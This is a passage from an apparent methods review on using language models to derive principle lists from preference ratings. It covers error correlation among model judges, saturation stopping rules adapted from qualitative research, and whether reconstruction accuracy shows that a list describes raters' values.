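*Advancing AI-driven thematic analysis in qualitative research* (Bennis and Mouwafaq, 2025) reports much closer agreement. Nine models analyzed 448 short answers from Moroccan students about how a person with scars from cutaneous leishmaniasis, a skin disease, might feel. Each model sorted the answers twice into five categories, such as a negative effect or no effect. Kappa was 0.78 to 0.99 between each model's two runs, and 0.63 to 0.79 with the categories from an earlier human analysis.

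The nine models also looked for themes, and after four attempts each, four of them had found all 24 sub-themes on a reference list, for a perfect Jaccard similarity of 1.00. The scoring explains much of the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that models write different codebooks. Bennis and Mouwafaq checked only whether each reference sub-theme was present, so their Jaccard similarity is the share of the 24 that a model found, and additional themes could not lower it. Two models could both score 1.00 and still differ in dozens of other themes.

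Combining four attempts also helped, because a sub-theme counted if it appeared in any of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found half the reference sub-themes in its first two attempts and 83 percent in its next two. Perplexity, an AI tool, had written the reference list from a published article, and NotebookLM, one of the nine systems in the comparison, decided which sub-themes matched.

Bennis and Mouwafaq do not compare the nine models with each other, although they could have done so directly because all nine sorted the same 448 answers.

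### Do two models count as two coders?

Hayes and Krippendorff say reliability data should come from observers who work independently and are common enough that other researchers could find similar ones. Models are easy to find until a company withdraws them, but their shared training makes their independence doubtful.

Researchers have measured this on tasks with known answers by checking whether models are wrong on the same items. If k judges have an average error correlation r, their combined votes carry about as much information as a smaller number of independent judges:

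$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

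*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem with preference pairs. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shopping, reports similar figures for a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations.

| Judges | Task | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
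| The same nine | Preference pairs | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Preference pairs | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Preference pairs | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations (*SynthAVE*) | Product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested on these pairs were the most accurate group, answering 91 to 93 percent correctly, and their mistakes were the most alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more errors. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one set of benchmark results and 60 percent on another. Using better models may therefore make a panel more accurate without making its members' errors more independent.

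Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the product study, error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier models. Combining frontier models with weaker open-weight ones helped more, because the two groups made quite different mistakes. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.8.

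People's mistakes overlap too. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the models. This estimate favors people because it draws each label at random from the pool of annotators, which ignores any habits that individual annotators carry from item to item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters.

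Nobody can calculate an error correlation for votes on principles, because there is no agreed answer to whether one reply is "more professional" than another. But if the error correlations from preference pairs also apply to these votes, the six models in Clifford and colleagues' experiment were equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.9 independent annotators.

However, shared training doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) had seven models look for synchronized activities, such as dancing or praying together, in descriptions of rituals. Average kappa was 0.23 between models, compared with 0.57 between two human coders. Some of the models were very small, and one of them marked nearly every activity as present in nearly every text. Low agreement can therefore mean that some of the coders were poor.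 GPT-5.4-nano may have lowered agreement on the principle votes in a similar way.

### What agreement between models can show

Disagreement between capable models is stronger evidence about a principle's wording than agreement is. If GPT-4o and Gemini have learned from much of the same text and still vote differently on "more professional", the wording probably leaves the decision open. If they agree, the wording may be clear, or both models may have the same habit. In the rusty pan example, every model might call the answer with numbered steps more professional because they all associate formatting with professionalism, while a person who knows about pans might disagree.

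How much this matters depends on who will use the list. Agreement among models is good evidence that another model would vote similarly, which is useful to a developer who wants a model to grade answers by these principles. Someone who publishes the list as an account of what people want also needs to know that people would read the principles the same way, and agreement among models is weaker evidence of that.

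Researchers can check whether a result depends on one company's models. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models behave when a user pushes them, used six models as coders, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These coders might have favored models from their own company, so the study recalculated the consensus three times, leaving out one company's coders each time. Every difference between companies remained. The same check on principle votes would show whether a principle stays near the top of the list without, for example, the OpenAI models, but it would not detect a tendency that all the companies' models share.

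Measured error correlation can also miss a shared weakness. Some judges tend to favor an answer because of its position, and Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on answer pairs where these judges had backed the losing answer. The majority's decisions became less reliable, but the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the ten judges look like six independent ones instead of 3.4. The formula averages over all pairs of judges, so it can suggest that they are mostly independent even when a few fail together often enough to change the majority's decision.

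Researchers could test the writing stage more directly by giving two models the same pairs with the winners assigned at random, so that the ratings contain no information about what the raters preferred. If both models still wrote principles about clarity and concrete examples, their agreement on the real ratings would be weak evidence of the raters' preferences.

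## When has enough data been read? Saturation

Two models can write identical lists from the same 500 ratings and both miss a principle that would have appeared in the next 500. Qualitative researchers face a similar problem when they decide how many interviews to conduct. Many stop at saturation, the point at which further data yield few or no new codes.

### Several meanings of one word

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the term "saturation" in 1967 as part of grounded theory, an approach in which researchers build a theory from their data instead of testing one they chose beforehand. They considered a category saturated when new data no longer helped them develop its properties, and they expected researchers to seek out very different groups of people before concluding that.

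Later authors used the word more loosely. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) identifies four senses, the first four in the table. The fifth comes from Hennink and colleagues, who distinguish code saturation (no new issues appear) from meaning saturation.

| Sense | Researchers stop when | Equivalent for a principle list |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical saturation | New data no longer develop the categories of a theory | New pairs no longer change how the principles fit together, such as which one wins a conflict |
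| Inductive thematic saturation | New data yield no new codes | New pairs yield no new principles |
| A priori thematic saturation | The data contain enough examples of codes chosen in advance | Each principle on an existing list applies to enough pairs |
| Data saturation | Interviewees repeat what others have already said | New pairs resemble pairs already in the sample |
| Meaning saturation | New data add nothing to the understanding of existing codes | New pairs reveal no new exceptions to a principle or new ways to read it |

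Meaning saturation usually takes longer than code saturation. *Finding a path in a methodological jungle*, a study of resilience in people with a disease, reports code saturation after 13 interviews and meaning saturation after 17. For one of its categories, "adapting to the disease", some interviewees meant managing alone and others meant using the help available to them. Similarly, "more specific" might appear on a principle list after ten pairs, but it could take hundreds more to learn that raters want exact temperatures in recipes and dates in history answers, and don't want such details in limericks.

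Saunders and colleagues describe every claim of saturation as a prediction about data nobody has seen. They also note that saturation is of little use in some kinds of qualitative research, such as studies of individual life stories.

### A stopping rule

A 2022 review by Hennink and Kaiser found that studies reached saturation after 12 to 13 interviews on average, according to *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric* (De Paoli and Mathis, 2024). *Promoting permanency in families with parental substance misuse*, which cites the review to justify its own 17 interviews, gives the range as 9 to 17. These numbers don't apply to preference data, because an interview reveals far more about a person's views than a single choice between two answers. A rule based on how often new codes appear is easier to transfer.

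Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, propose such a rule. Researchers count the distinct codes in the first few interviews, called the base, and then look at later interviews in short overlapping runs:

$$\text{new information} = \frac{\text{new codes in the latest run}}{\text{codes in the base}}$$

They stop when the result falls to a threshold they have chosen, such as 5 percent.

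Suppose a model reads preference pairs in batches of 100, and the first four batches yield 40 distinct principles. The fifth batch adds two principles and the sixth adds one, so the first run of two batches has 3/40, or 7.5 percent, new information. This is above 5 percent, so the model reads another batch. The seventh batch adds nothing, so the next run, the sixth and seventh batches, has 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and the researcher stops. In the notation of Guest and colleagues, saturation occurred at batch 5+2, where the "+2" refers to the last two batches, which only confirmed it.

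Guest and colleagues tested the rule on three sets of interviews that human analysts had already coded. They drew 10,000 random samples from each set and checked where the rule would have stopped. With a 5 percent threshold, it typically stopped after 6 to 12 interviews, when the analysts would have found 62 to 83 percent of the codes in the full dataset. Requiring a run with no new codes at all raised this only to between 69 and 90 percent. (The test may be slightly harsh, since it could draw the same interview twice, and a repeated interview never adds a code.)

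The lowest figures came from interviews with women in Kenya and South Africa, the most varied of the three samples. People who rate chatbot answers are probably at least as varied, and they can ask about anything. A rule that misses a third of the codes in those interviews could therefore easily miss more in preference data.

The rule is also easier to manipulate with preference data, because a batch of pairs can be any size, whereas an interview is a natural unit. Suppose the base contains 40 principles and new ones appear at a steady rate of two per 100 pairs. A run of two 100-pair batches would contain about four new principles, or 10 percent of the base. With the same base, a run of two 25-pair batches would contain about one, or 2.5 percent, and would pass. Researchers should therefore fix the batch size before they start.

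### A model's codes keep coming

De Paoli and Mathis made the first attempt to measure saturation in coding by a language model. GPT-3.5 read one interview at a time, with no memory of the others, and listed up to about 15 codes for it. A second prompt then had the model check whether any code on a running list conveyed the same idea as the new one. The procedure added the new code to the list only if no code there did.

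| Interviews | Codes before merging | Codes after merging | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with university teachers of data science | 135 | 53 | 0.39 |
| 39 with software engineers | 534 | 66 | 0.12 |

They expected the number of distinct codes to rise quickly and then level off, but for the teachers it rose in a nearly straight line. Ten interviews may have been too few, so they tried the larger dataset. The curve flattened in places but was still climbing at the 39th interview, three times the average number needed to reach saturation in Hennink and Kaiser's review.

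De Paoli and Mathis argue that there is saturation nonetheless and propose the ratio in the last column as a measure of it. A ratio near 0 means the model mostly repeats earlier codes, and a ratio near 1 means almost every code is new. They interpret the lower ratio for the engineers' interviews as stronger saturation and suggest that these interviews may have been more uniform.

The ratio measures repetition, but it can fall even if new codes never become rarer. The first interview with an engineer produced 11 codes, all necessarily new. If every later interview had added the same number of new codes, about 1.4, the ratio would have dropped to 0.18 by the tenth interview and 0.14 by the twentieth, before settling near 0.1. De Paoli and Mathis describe a similar curve and treat its flattening as saturation. Under the rule from Guest and colleagues, however, with a base of four interviews,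 every run would yield about 19 percent new information at this steady rate, so a researcher following the rule would never stop.

They explain the straight line by arguing that an interview topic has hundreds of possible codes, so a few dozen interviews barely begin to exhaust them. They compare coding to drawing marbles of different colors from a very large bag. But if there were 300 equally likely codes, 39 interviews with about 14 codes each would have produced around 250 distinct codes instead of 66. The results fit better with a small set of common codes that recur and many rare ones.

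Mistakes in merging could also produce a straight line. Only about one in ten of the codes from each later interview counted as new. If the model missed one duplicate in ten, the list would grow at about this rate even if the later interviews contained nothing new. De Paoli and Mathis compared the embeddings of the 66 final codes and found no two with a cosine similarity of 1. This check rules out identical codes but not close paraphrases.

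### Merging decides what counts as new

Human coders create fewer duplicate codes because they can reuse a code from an earlier interview. A model that reads each interview separately can't do this, so its count of new codes depends on how the researcher removes duplicates afterward.

*Further Explorations on the Use of Large Language Models for Thematic Analysis* (De Paoli, 2024) shows that changing the length limit on code descriptions can change the number of codes a model finds in the same data. GPT-3.5 was prompted to generate as many codes as it needed from 15 interviews with qualitative researchers. With descriptions of up to 40 words, it wrote 183 codes, of which 93 remained after merging. With descriptions of up to 15 words, it wrote 211, of which 144 remained, about 55 percent more. De Paoli suggests that shorter descriptions left the model room for more codes. They also give it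 less information for identifying duplicates, which might explain why fewer codes merged.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, instead merges codes in rounds, as in a knockout tournament. GPT-4o combines the duplicate codes from two interviews, then compares the resulting list with the list from another pair, until one list remains. For interviews about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, this reduced 146 codes from parents to 52 and 115 codes from practitioners to 49. When De Paoli analyzed both groups together, 273 codes became 84.

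De Paoli again treats the ratio of distinct codes to all codes as a sign of saturation. But the final list doesn't show how many codes each additional interview contributed, so a researcher can't tell from it whether new codes were becoming rarer. To find out, they would have to repeat the procedure with 5, 10 and 20 interviews and compare the results.

Another approach is to show the model the existing codes before it reads new text. *LOGOS* (2025) prompts the model to favor reusing codes and to mark any new one "NEW:". *Thematic Analysis with Open-Source Generative AI and Machine Learning* (2024) uses a stronger instruction, prompting the model to make every effort to use existing codes and to answer "No new codes needed" if it would not add one. Such instructions should prevent many duplicates, but they may also lead a model to put a new idea under an existing code that doesn't fit. For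 example, it could code a complaint about being lectured as "prefers concise answers".

A coder who uses broad categories will also run out of new ones sooner. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), one model stopped producing new codes after 15 participants. The human coder needed all 99 transcripts to reach saturation on how realistic people found a virtual reality simulation. The human had 11 detailed codes for realism, while the models had eight. The models' earlier saturation may therefore reflect how finely they divided the topic more than how much the interviews contained.

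Guest and colleagues argue that their rule largely avoids this problem, because finer coding increases the number of codes in both the base and each run. That holds only if the two numbers grow in proportion, but detailed codes tend to be rarer, so more of them will appear late.

Saunders and colleagues conclude more generally that saturation follows automatically from coding decisions and so can't serve as an independent check on the quality of those decisions.

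Principles have the same problem. The lists that Clifford and colleagues derived from PRISM include principles favoring "more detailed subtopics", "more detailed meal descriptions" and "more detailed cleaning steps". Suppose all three appear in one run, after a base of 40 principles that already includes "more detailed". A researcher who keeps them separate would count three new principles, or 7.5 percent of the base, and keep reading. One who merges them into "more detailed" would count none and stop.

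Under the strict merger, the list might never stop growing. Inverse Constitutional AI asks a model to suggest rules for every pair or small group of pairs it reads, so reading more pairs always produces more suggestions. The model can always suggest a rule that favors more detail on another subject, even if raters' preferences contain nothing new.

### How long should the list be?

Studies of principle lists have asked a different question: how many principles to keep.

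Clifford and colleagues built lists of increasing length and predicted raters' choices by a majority vote of the principles on each list. For ICAI+, the version that rewrites principles, accuracy improved only marginally after 20 to 30 principles. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy fell beyond that point because the weaker principles added later could outvote the better ones. They therefore used lists of 30 principles.

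This experiment varied the length of the list, not the number of pairs the model had read, so it can't show whether another thousand pairs would have produced better candidates. Each ICAI+ run also generated only 50 principles, so a list of 30 used more than half of the pool. Some of the plateau may therefore reflect a shortage of good candidates.

When DeepSeek v3.1 Chat wrote plain principles for AlpacaEval, a list of 30 was long enough for accuracy to level off, but much of the final list described individual conversations rather than recurring preferences. The median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs, and at least half of the 30 applied to none of the 128 test pairs.

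Movva and colleagues limited their autoencoder to 32 features to avoid repetition. On the Community Alignment dataset, the share of repeated features was 25 percent with 32 features and 44 percent with 128. But the longer list also had three times as many distinct features, so 32 features can't have covered all the differences in the data.

Some of the additional features may have been finer versions of the original ones, such as separate features for bullet points and numbered steps where the shorter list had one for formatting. Readers may not need that much detail, which is a good reason to prefer 32 features, but choosing a list for its readability doesn't show that it is saturated.

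### What a plateau in accuracy leaves out

Stopping when accuracy plateaus is still sensible if the only goal is to predict ratings with a short list. The plateau is much weaker evidence that the list contains everything that could be learned from the ratings, because reading more data can add new principles without improving accuracy.

A new principle can add content without improving predictions. Suppose raters value both accuracy and detail, and the more accurate answer is usually the more detailed one. Once "more detailed" is on the list, adding "more accurate" will change few predictions. A qualitative researcher would still keep both codes because they describe very different reasons for choosing an answer.

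Accuracy can also improve without new content. In a majority vote, three versions of "more specific" give that preference three votes. If raters care about it more than anything else on the list, the repetition improves the predictions, even though a reader learns nothing from the second and third versions.

Principles that rarely apply have the least effect on accuracy. Suppose that in one of every 500 pairs, one answer gives dangerous medical advice, and raters always reject it. A principle against such advice could raise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. An accuracy of 65 percent measured on 400 test pairs, the number that Clifford and colleagues used for PRISM and Chatbot Arena, has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the improvement would not be visible on a graph. Accuracy also gives every pair equal weight, whether the rejected answer recommends a dangerous dose or lacks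 a bullet point.

The model may never encounter such a pair. A random sample of 520 pairs would contain none about 35 percent of the time, and a sample of 800 about 20 percent of the time. If the model did write the principle, Inverse Constitutional AI would remove it because it requires a minimum coverage of 10 percent. Most ICAI+ runs, which require 2 percent, would also remove the principle if its coverage in the filtering sample were typical.

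Looking deliberately for varied cases, as Glaser and Strauss recommended, would help here. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation by Fugard and Potts: if 10 percent of a population would mention a theme, a random sample of 29 people has an 80 percent chance of including at least two who do. By the same arithmetic, if dangerous advice appears in one of every 500 preference pairs overall but in one of ten about medicine, a model would need to read about 1,500 random pairs to have an 80 percent chance of seeing at least two examples, but only 29 pairs if they were all about medicine.

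A researcher could therefore sort pairs by topic, sample from each topic, and apply the stopping rule within each one as well as to the whole dataset. But the researcher would have to choose the topics, so a rare concern that fits none of them could still be missed.

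## Does predicting the ratings show that the principles are right?

Researchers usually judge a principle list by its reconstruction accuracy, the share of held-out ratings that it helps to predict correctly. Clifford and colleagues define it as

$$RA(E) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i\right]$$

Here n is the number of held-out pairs, y_i is the rater's choice on pair i, and ŷ_i is the predicted choice. The bracket equals 1 when the two choices match and 0 when they don't. E is the executor, which turns the list into choices. It can be a language model that reads the whole list and picks an answer, or a rule that counts votes on the individual principles.

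A high score is tempting evidence that a list is right, since nobody has to ask the raters anything. Papers rarely spell out the argument behind it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The list predicts ratings that played no part in writing it.
2. A list that predicts such ratings contains information about them.
3. A list that contains information about the ratings explains them.
4. A list that explains the ratings describes what the raters value.
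5. So the list describes what the raters value.

The argument is weak because it uses "explains" in two senses. In statistics, a variable explains an outcome if it accounts for some of the variation in it, and step 3 is true almost by definition in that sense. Step 4 depends on the everyday sense, in which an explanation gives the rater's reason. Step 1 also needs checking, because the list may get credit for predictions that the executor would have made without it.

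### Recovering rules that researchers planted

The best evidence for the argument comes from ratings that followed rules the researchers had chosen. Findeis and colleagues built three such datasets, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The orthogonal set used the rules about cats, colors and ice cream, which a language model should have no strong tendency to follow or break. The ratings in the aligned set favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the unaligned set reversed those ratings. The researchers also reversed the human ratings in AlpacaEval. A language model then chose between the answers in each pair, with and without a list that the method had derived.

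| Ratings | Judge | Correct with no list | Correct with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Aligned | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| Unaligned | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 39% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo never picked the false, useless or rude answer without a list, but did so 84 percent of the time with one. Its own preferences can't account for that, so the lists must have carried information about the ratings. On the reversed AlpacaEval ratings, GPT-3.5 Turbo used the same lists as GPT-4o and hardly improved, so a poor score can come from a bad list or from a judge that fails to follow the list.

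Findeis and colleagues describe the color rule in the orthogonal set as green over blue, but their best list has two principles favoring blue and none favoring green. That list matched 29 of the 30 ratings. If the ratings had favored green, it should have missed most of the ten color pairs and matched only about 20 ratings. The ratings therefore probably favored blue, in which case the list describes the color rule correctly and the researchers' description is wrong.

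These tests have two gaps. First, Findeis and colleagues scored each list on the same 30 pairs that produced it, so they did not test step 1 of the argument. They also fine-tuned and scored a reward model in this way. It got 100 percent on all three sets, which they warn overstates how well it would do on new pairs. Five short principles can store much less information about 30 ratings than a neural network can, but the lists' scores are probably somewhat too high as well.

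The pairs are also too uniform to separate similar rules. In all ten pairs for the truthfulness rule, the question is what the capital of the United States is, and the false answers give reasons why it is Paris. "Select the truthful answer" and "select the answer that names Washington" therefore predict the same ratings. One list derived from the reversed ratings scored 100 percent and contains both a principle favoring inaccurate information and one favoring "incorrect details about the US capital". Only someone who knows which rule the researchers planted can tell which principle is the right description.

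The reversed AlpacaEval test is more realistic because it uses ordinary answers and held-out pairs. When Findeis and colleagues repeated it with 324 test pairs instead of 65, GPT-4o still improved from 34 to 61 percent. Two Claude models that used one of GPT-4o's lists also improved, one from 24 to 59 percent and the other from 37 to 60 percent, so the wording helped models that had not written it.

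However, a single instruction to pick the worse answer might have worked as well as five principles. Reversing every choice GPT-4o made without a list gives 72 percent, more than the 66 percent it reached with the lists. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest that a few principles that oppose the model's preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", which reverses its choices even on pairs that no principle covers. The test is good evidence that the lists conveyed the direction of the ratings to the judge, but weaker evidence that each principle was correct.

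Researchers can also check the recovered categories without predicting anything. *Thematic Analysis with Open-Source Generative AI and Machine Learning* does this for a codebook-writing procedure called GATOS. Language models generated eight themes with eight sub-themes each for each of three imaginary workplace surveys, then wrote responses to fit them. Removing duplicates left 60, 61 and 63 sub-themes. GATOS produced 89, 75 and 110 themes from the responses.

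The paper reports that fewer than 5 percent of the sub-themes lacked a clear match, and some matches were nearly word for word. Two of the worst matches were for "avoiding blame", whose closest themes were "personal bias management" and "negative behaviors and their impact", and "financial rewards for whistleblowing", whose closest match left out the rewards.

This result doesn't account for the themes that GATOS added. Even if each sub-theme matched a different theme, 90 of the 274 themes would be left over. Some of these probably describe real content, because the generated responses often went beyond their assigned sub-theme. But real data doesn't come with a list of correct themes, so a reader couldn't tell which ones were extra. The task may also have been unusually easy. Mistral-Nemo, one of the models that wrote the responses, also summarized them for GATOS, and the paper acknowledges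 that generated text may be easier for language models to analyze than human text.

A stronger test of principle lists would combine the two designs. Researchers could plant several rules in varied, realistic pairs and make some of the ratings inconsistent. They could then report how many of the planted rules the list included, how many extra principles it contained, and how well it predicted the ratings of new pairs.

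### How much of the ratings a list captures

Real ratings come with no known correct list of principles, but researchers can compare a list's predictions with the best ones available. Movva and colleagues used the 32 features that their sparse autoencoder finds in each dataset to predict which answer won. They compared the results with those of a reward model that they had fine-tuned on the same kind of ratings.

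The measure here is the area under the curve (AUC). For two randomly chosen pairs of answers, one that the first answer won and one that it lost, the AUC is the probability that the prediction model gives the first answer a higher chance of winning in the pair it won. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1.

| Dataset | AUC, 32 features | AUC, reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
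|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit comments | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

On Arena, the features capture nearly everything that the reward model captures about raters' preferences. On HH-RLHF, they miss more than two thirds of it, and the missing part can't be noise, because the reward model predicts it. Movva and colleagues suggest that it may include things that are hard to see without the prompt, such as whether an answer is correct for that question. The HH-RLHF features predict better than chance, but they are far from a full account of the raters' preferences.

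The regression behind these figures has an advantage over a language model judge because it has no preferences of its own. But it uses the features' numerical values, not the written descriptions that people read, so the average of 0.672 is evidence only that the features contain some information about the ratings. The descriptions would probably predict the ratings less accurately, because they match the features only loosely.

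### A judge that does well without a list

Most studies use a language model as the judge. Such a model has already learned from human feedback what people tend to like, so it can predict without a list that a rater will prefer the answer that is on topic and clearly written. On the original AlpacaEval ratings, GPT-4o predicted the raters' choice correctly 73 percent of the time with no list and 68 percent with one. Findeis and colleagues think it probably focused on the five principles even where its own, more detailed judgment of quality would have been more accurate.

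Another judge made up principles for each pair just before choosing, without having seen any ratings, and was right 69 percent of the time. Principles that did not come from the ratings therefore did as well here as a list that scores 68 percent, which is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The useful measure is therefore how much more accurate a judge is with the list than without it. The lists raised accuracy by 49 points on the orthogonal set and lowered it by 4 on the original AlpacaEval ratings. Clifford and colleagues report their main results without this baseline, so it is impossible to tell how much of their judges' accuracy came from the lists. They acknowledge that some of it comes from the judge's "implicit policy".

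A gain of zero doesn't show that a list is wrong, either. If raters like concrete examples and the judge already favors them, then "select the answer with concrete examples" describes the ratings accurately but doesn't improve the predictions. Findeis and colleagues make this point about their AlpacaEval results. This limits the method, because accuracy is most informative when the ratings conflict with the judge's preferences or are unrelated to them, and most people who want a principle list have ordinary ratings.

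One remedy is to tell the judge to ignore its own opinion and choose at random if no rule applies, as Findeis and colleagues did for individual Arena users and for the two regional groups in PRISM. The instruction may not have been enough. For one Arena user with 12 ratings, the judge, GPT-4o, predicted the ratings correctly 93 percent of the time with a list derived from them, and 83 percent of the time with either no list or a list derived from a different user's ratings. Either the two users wanted similar things or the judge was still following its own opinion.

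Swapping lists in this way is a good control, since the judge stays the same and only the principles change. The PRISM results are clearer:

| Ratings from | Own group's list | No list | Other group's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 pairs) | 77% | 58% | 50% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 61% | 57% | 38% |

GPT-4o predicted a group's ratings less accurately with the other group's list than with no list, so it was using the list's content. But each group's own list again came from the pairs used to score it, which weakens the result. With a few hundred ratings per group, researchers could repeat the swap on held-out pairs.

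### One list, two answers

Another remedy is to have a model vote on each principle separately and use a fixed rule to turn the votes into a final choice. The model's own preferences then have less influence, though a general preference for one answer could still affect its vote on which is "more professional". Someone also has to pick the rule, because the list doesn't contain one.

Suppose a list has three principles, and a researcher knows how often each has matched the raters' choices. The votes on the two answers about the rusty pan might be as follows.

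| Select the answer that... | Right on past pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| gives exact settings | 70% | B, which has the oven temperature |
| is concise | 58% | A, which has two sentences |
| avoids irrelevant remarks | 56% | A, which doesn't wish the user luck |

A majority vote selects A by two to one, but a priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, selects B. Both rules use the whole list correctly.

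A researcher could try to settle the matter by weighting the votes. If the principles' errors are independent, the natural weight for a principle with accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)). The vote for B then has a weight of 0.85 and the two votes for A total 0.56 (0.32 + 0.24), so B wins. If the two principles favoring A had each been right 65 percent of the time, their combined weight would have been 1.24 and A would have won. The choice therefore depends on the principles' accuracies, which the list doesn't include.

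Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters by changing the executor while keeping each list of principles fixed. They used lists of 30 principles from six models on three datasets. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs and how often each rule matched the judge's choice.

| Executor | Plain principles: accuracy | Same choice as judge | ICAI+ principles: accuracy | Same choice as judge |
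|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 64.5% | – | 65.5% | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 73.4% | 64.6% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 71.0% | 62.5% | 75.2% |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 67.3% | 62.3% | 74.8% |

With plain principles, the judge and the majority vote differ by only four points in accuracy but choose different answers on more than a quarter of pairs. The averages imply that both were right on about 49 percent of pairs, both were wrong on 24 percent, only the judge was right on 15 percent, and only the majority vote was right on 11 percent. A developer who used one of these lists to label new data would get quite different labels from the judge than from the majority vote, and the list gives no grounds for preferring either set.

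Part of the judge's advantage probably doesn't come from weighing principles. Plain principles are often so narrow that few apply to a given pair, and when votes tie, the majority rule picks the first answer. The rule is then close to guessing, while the judge can use its own preferences. With DeepSeek v3.1 Chat's very narrow list for AlpacaEval, the judge still got 68 percent of the test pairs right, while the majority vote got 62 percent.

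The results on training pairs suggest the same thing. The majority vote's accuracy fell from 69.5 percent on training pairs to 60.7 percent on test pairs, while the judge's fell only from 66.4 to 64.5 percent. Some of this difference was inevitable, because Clifford and colleagues had picked the principles that made the majority vote most accurate on the training pairs. But a judge that relied mostly on its own preferences would also be nearly as accurate on new pairs as on the training pairs, even if the list worked poorly on the new ones.

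Single decision trees did worst. A tree can represent any rule, but some rules require a very large tree. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote over an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles that is at least 16,384 endpoints, while a priority vote needs only 59. A tree small enough to read therefore tends to behave like a priority vote, and with ICAI+ principles the two made the same choice on 95.5 percent of pairs. The ratings seem to fit a sum of many weak considerations better than a strict order of importance, although the differences are small.

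ICAI+ partly answers the objection. With its principles, the majority vote's accuracy was within a point of the judge's, well inside the margin of error. The share of pairs that both got right rose to about 54 percent, while the share that both got wrong stayed at 24 percent. Someone who wants an explanation can therefore use a rule that anyone can check by hand, with almost no loss of accuracy. The vote's accuracy also strengthens step 1 of the argument, because a majority vote can't supply principles missing from the list. But the vote and the judge still give different answers on more than a fifth of pairs, so anyone who publishes a list should also publish the rule for combining its principles.

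### Other lists and other causes

Even a list with a published rule and a clear gain over the baseline may not be the only one that predicts the ratings well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that very different lists may perform equally well. They relate this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For example, the PRISM lists from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini are very different but nearly equal in accuracy, so their accuracy can't settle which is right.

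However, lists that score equally well may each be partly right. Movva and colleagues took the top ten results from their own method and from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets and put both sets into one regression. Of the 50 results from each method, 34 of Movva and colleagues' descriptions and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's principles still predicted the ratings. If the two methods had found the same preferences in different words, most of the results from one should have become redundant. Each method had found something the other missed, so neither list was complete.

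It is harder to show that a principle caused the ratings. A principle can predict ratings because raters used it or because it correlates with something else they used. In PRISM, Group A's lists favored concise answers, but the group had preferred Mistral-7b in every pair, so any trait that distinguished Mistral's answers would have predicted these ratings. If those answers were also blunter, a principle about bluntness would have predicted the ratings just as well, and the raters might have liked the bluntness and only tolerated the brevity. Finding out which trait mattered would require long, blunt answers and short, tactful ones.

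Step 4 of the argument fails here because accuracy measures whether a principle predicts the ratings, and a principle can predict them for many reasons. Movva and colleagues doubted that answers about sustainability did poorly because raters disliked environmentalism. Part of their evidence was that 75 percent of the raters had described their politics as center or left-leaning, which is information that the ratings don't contain.

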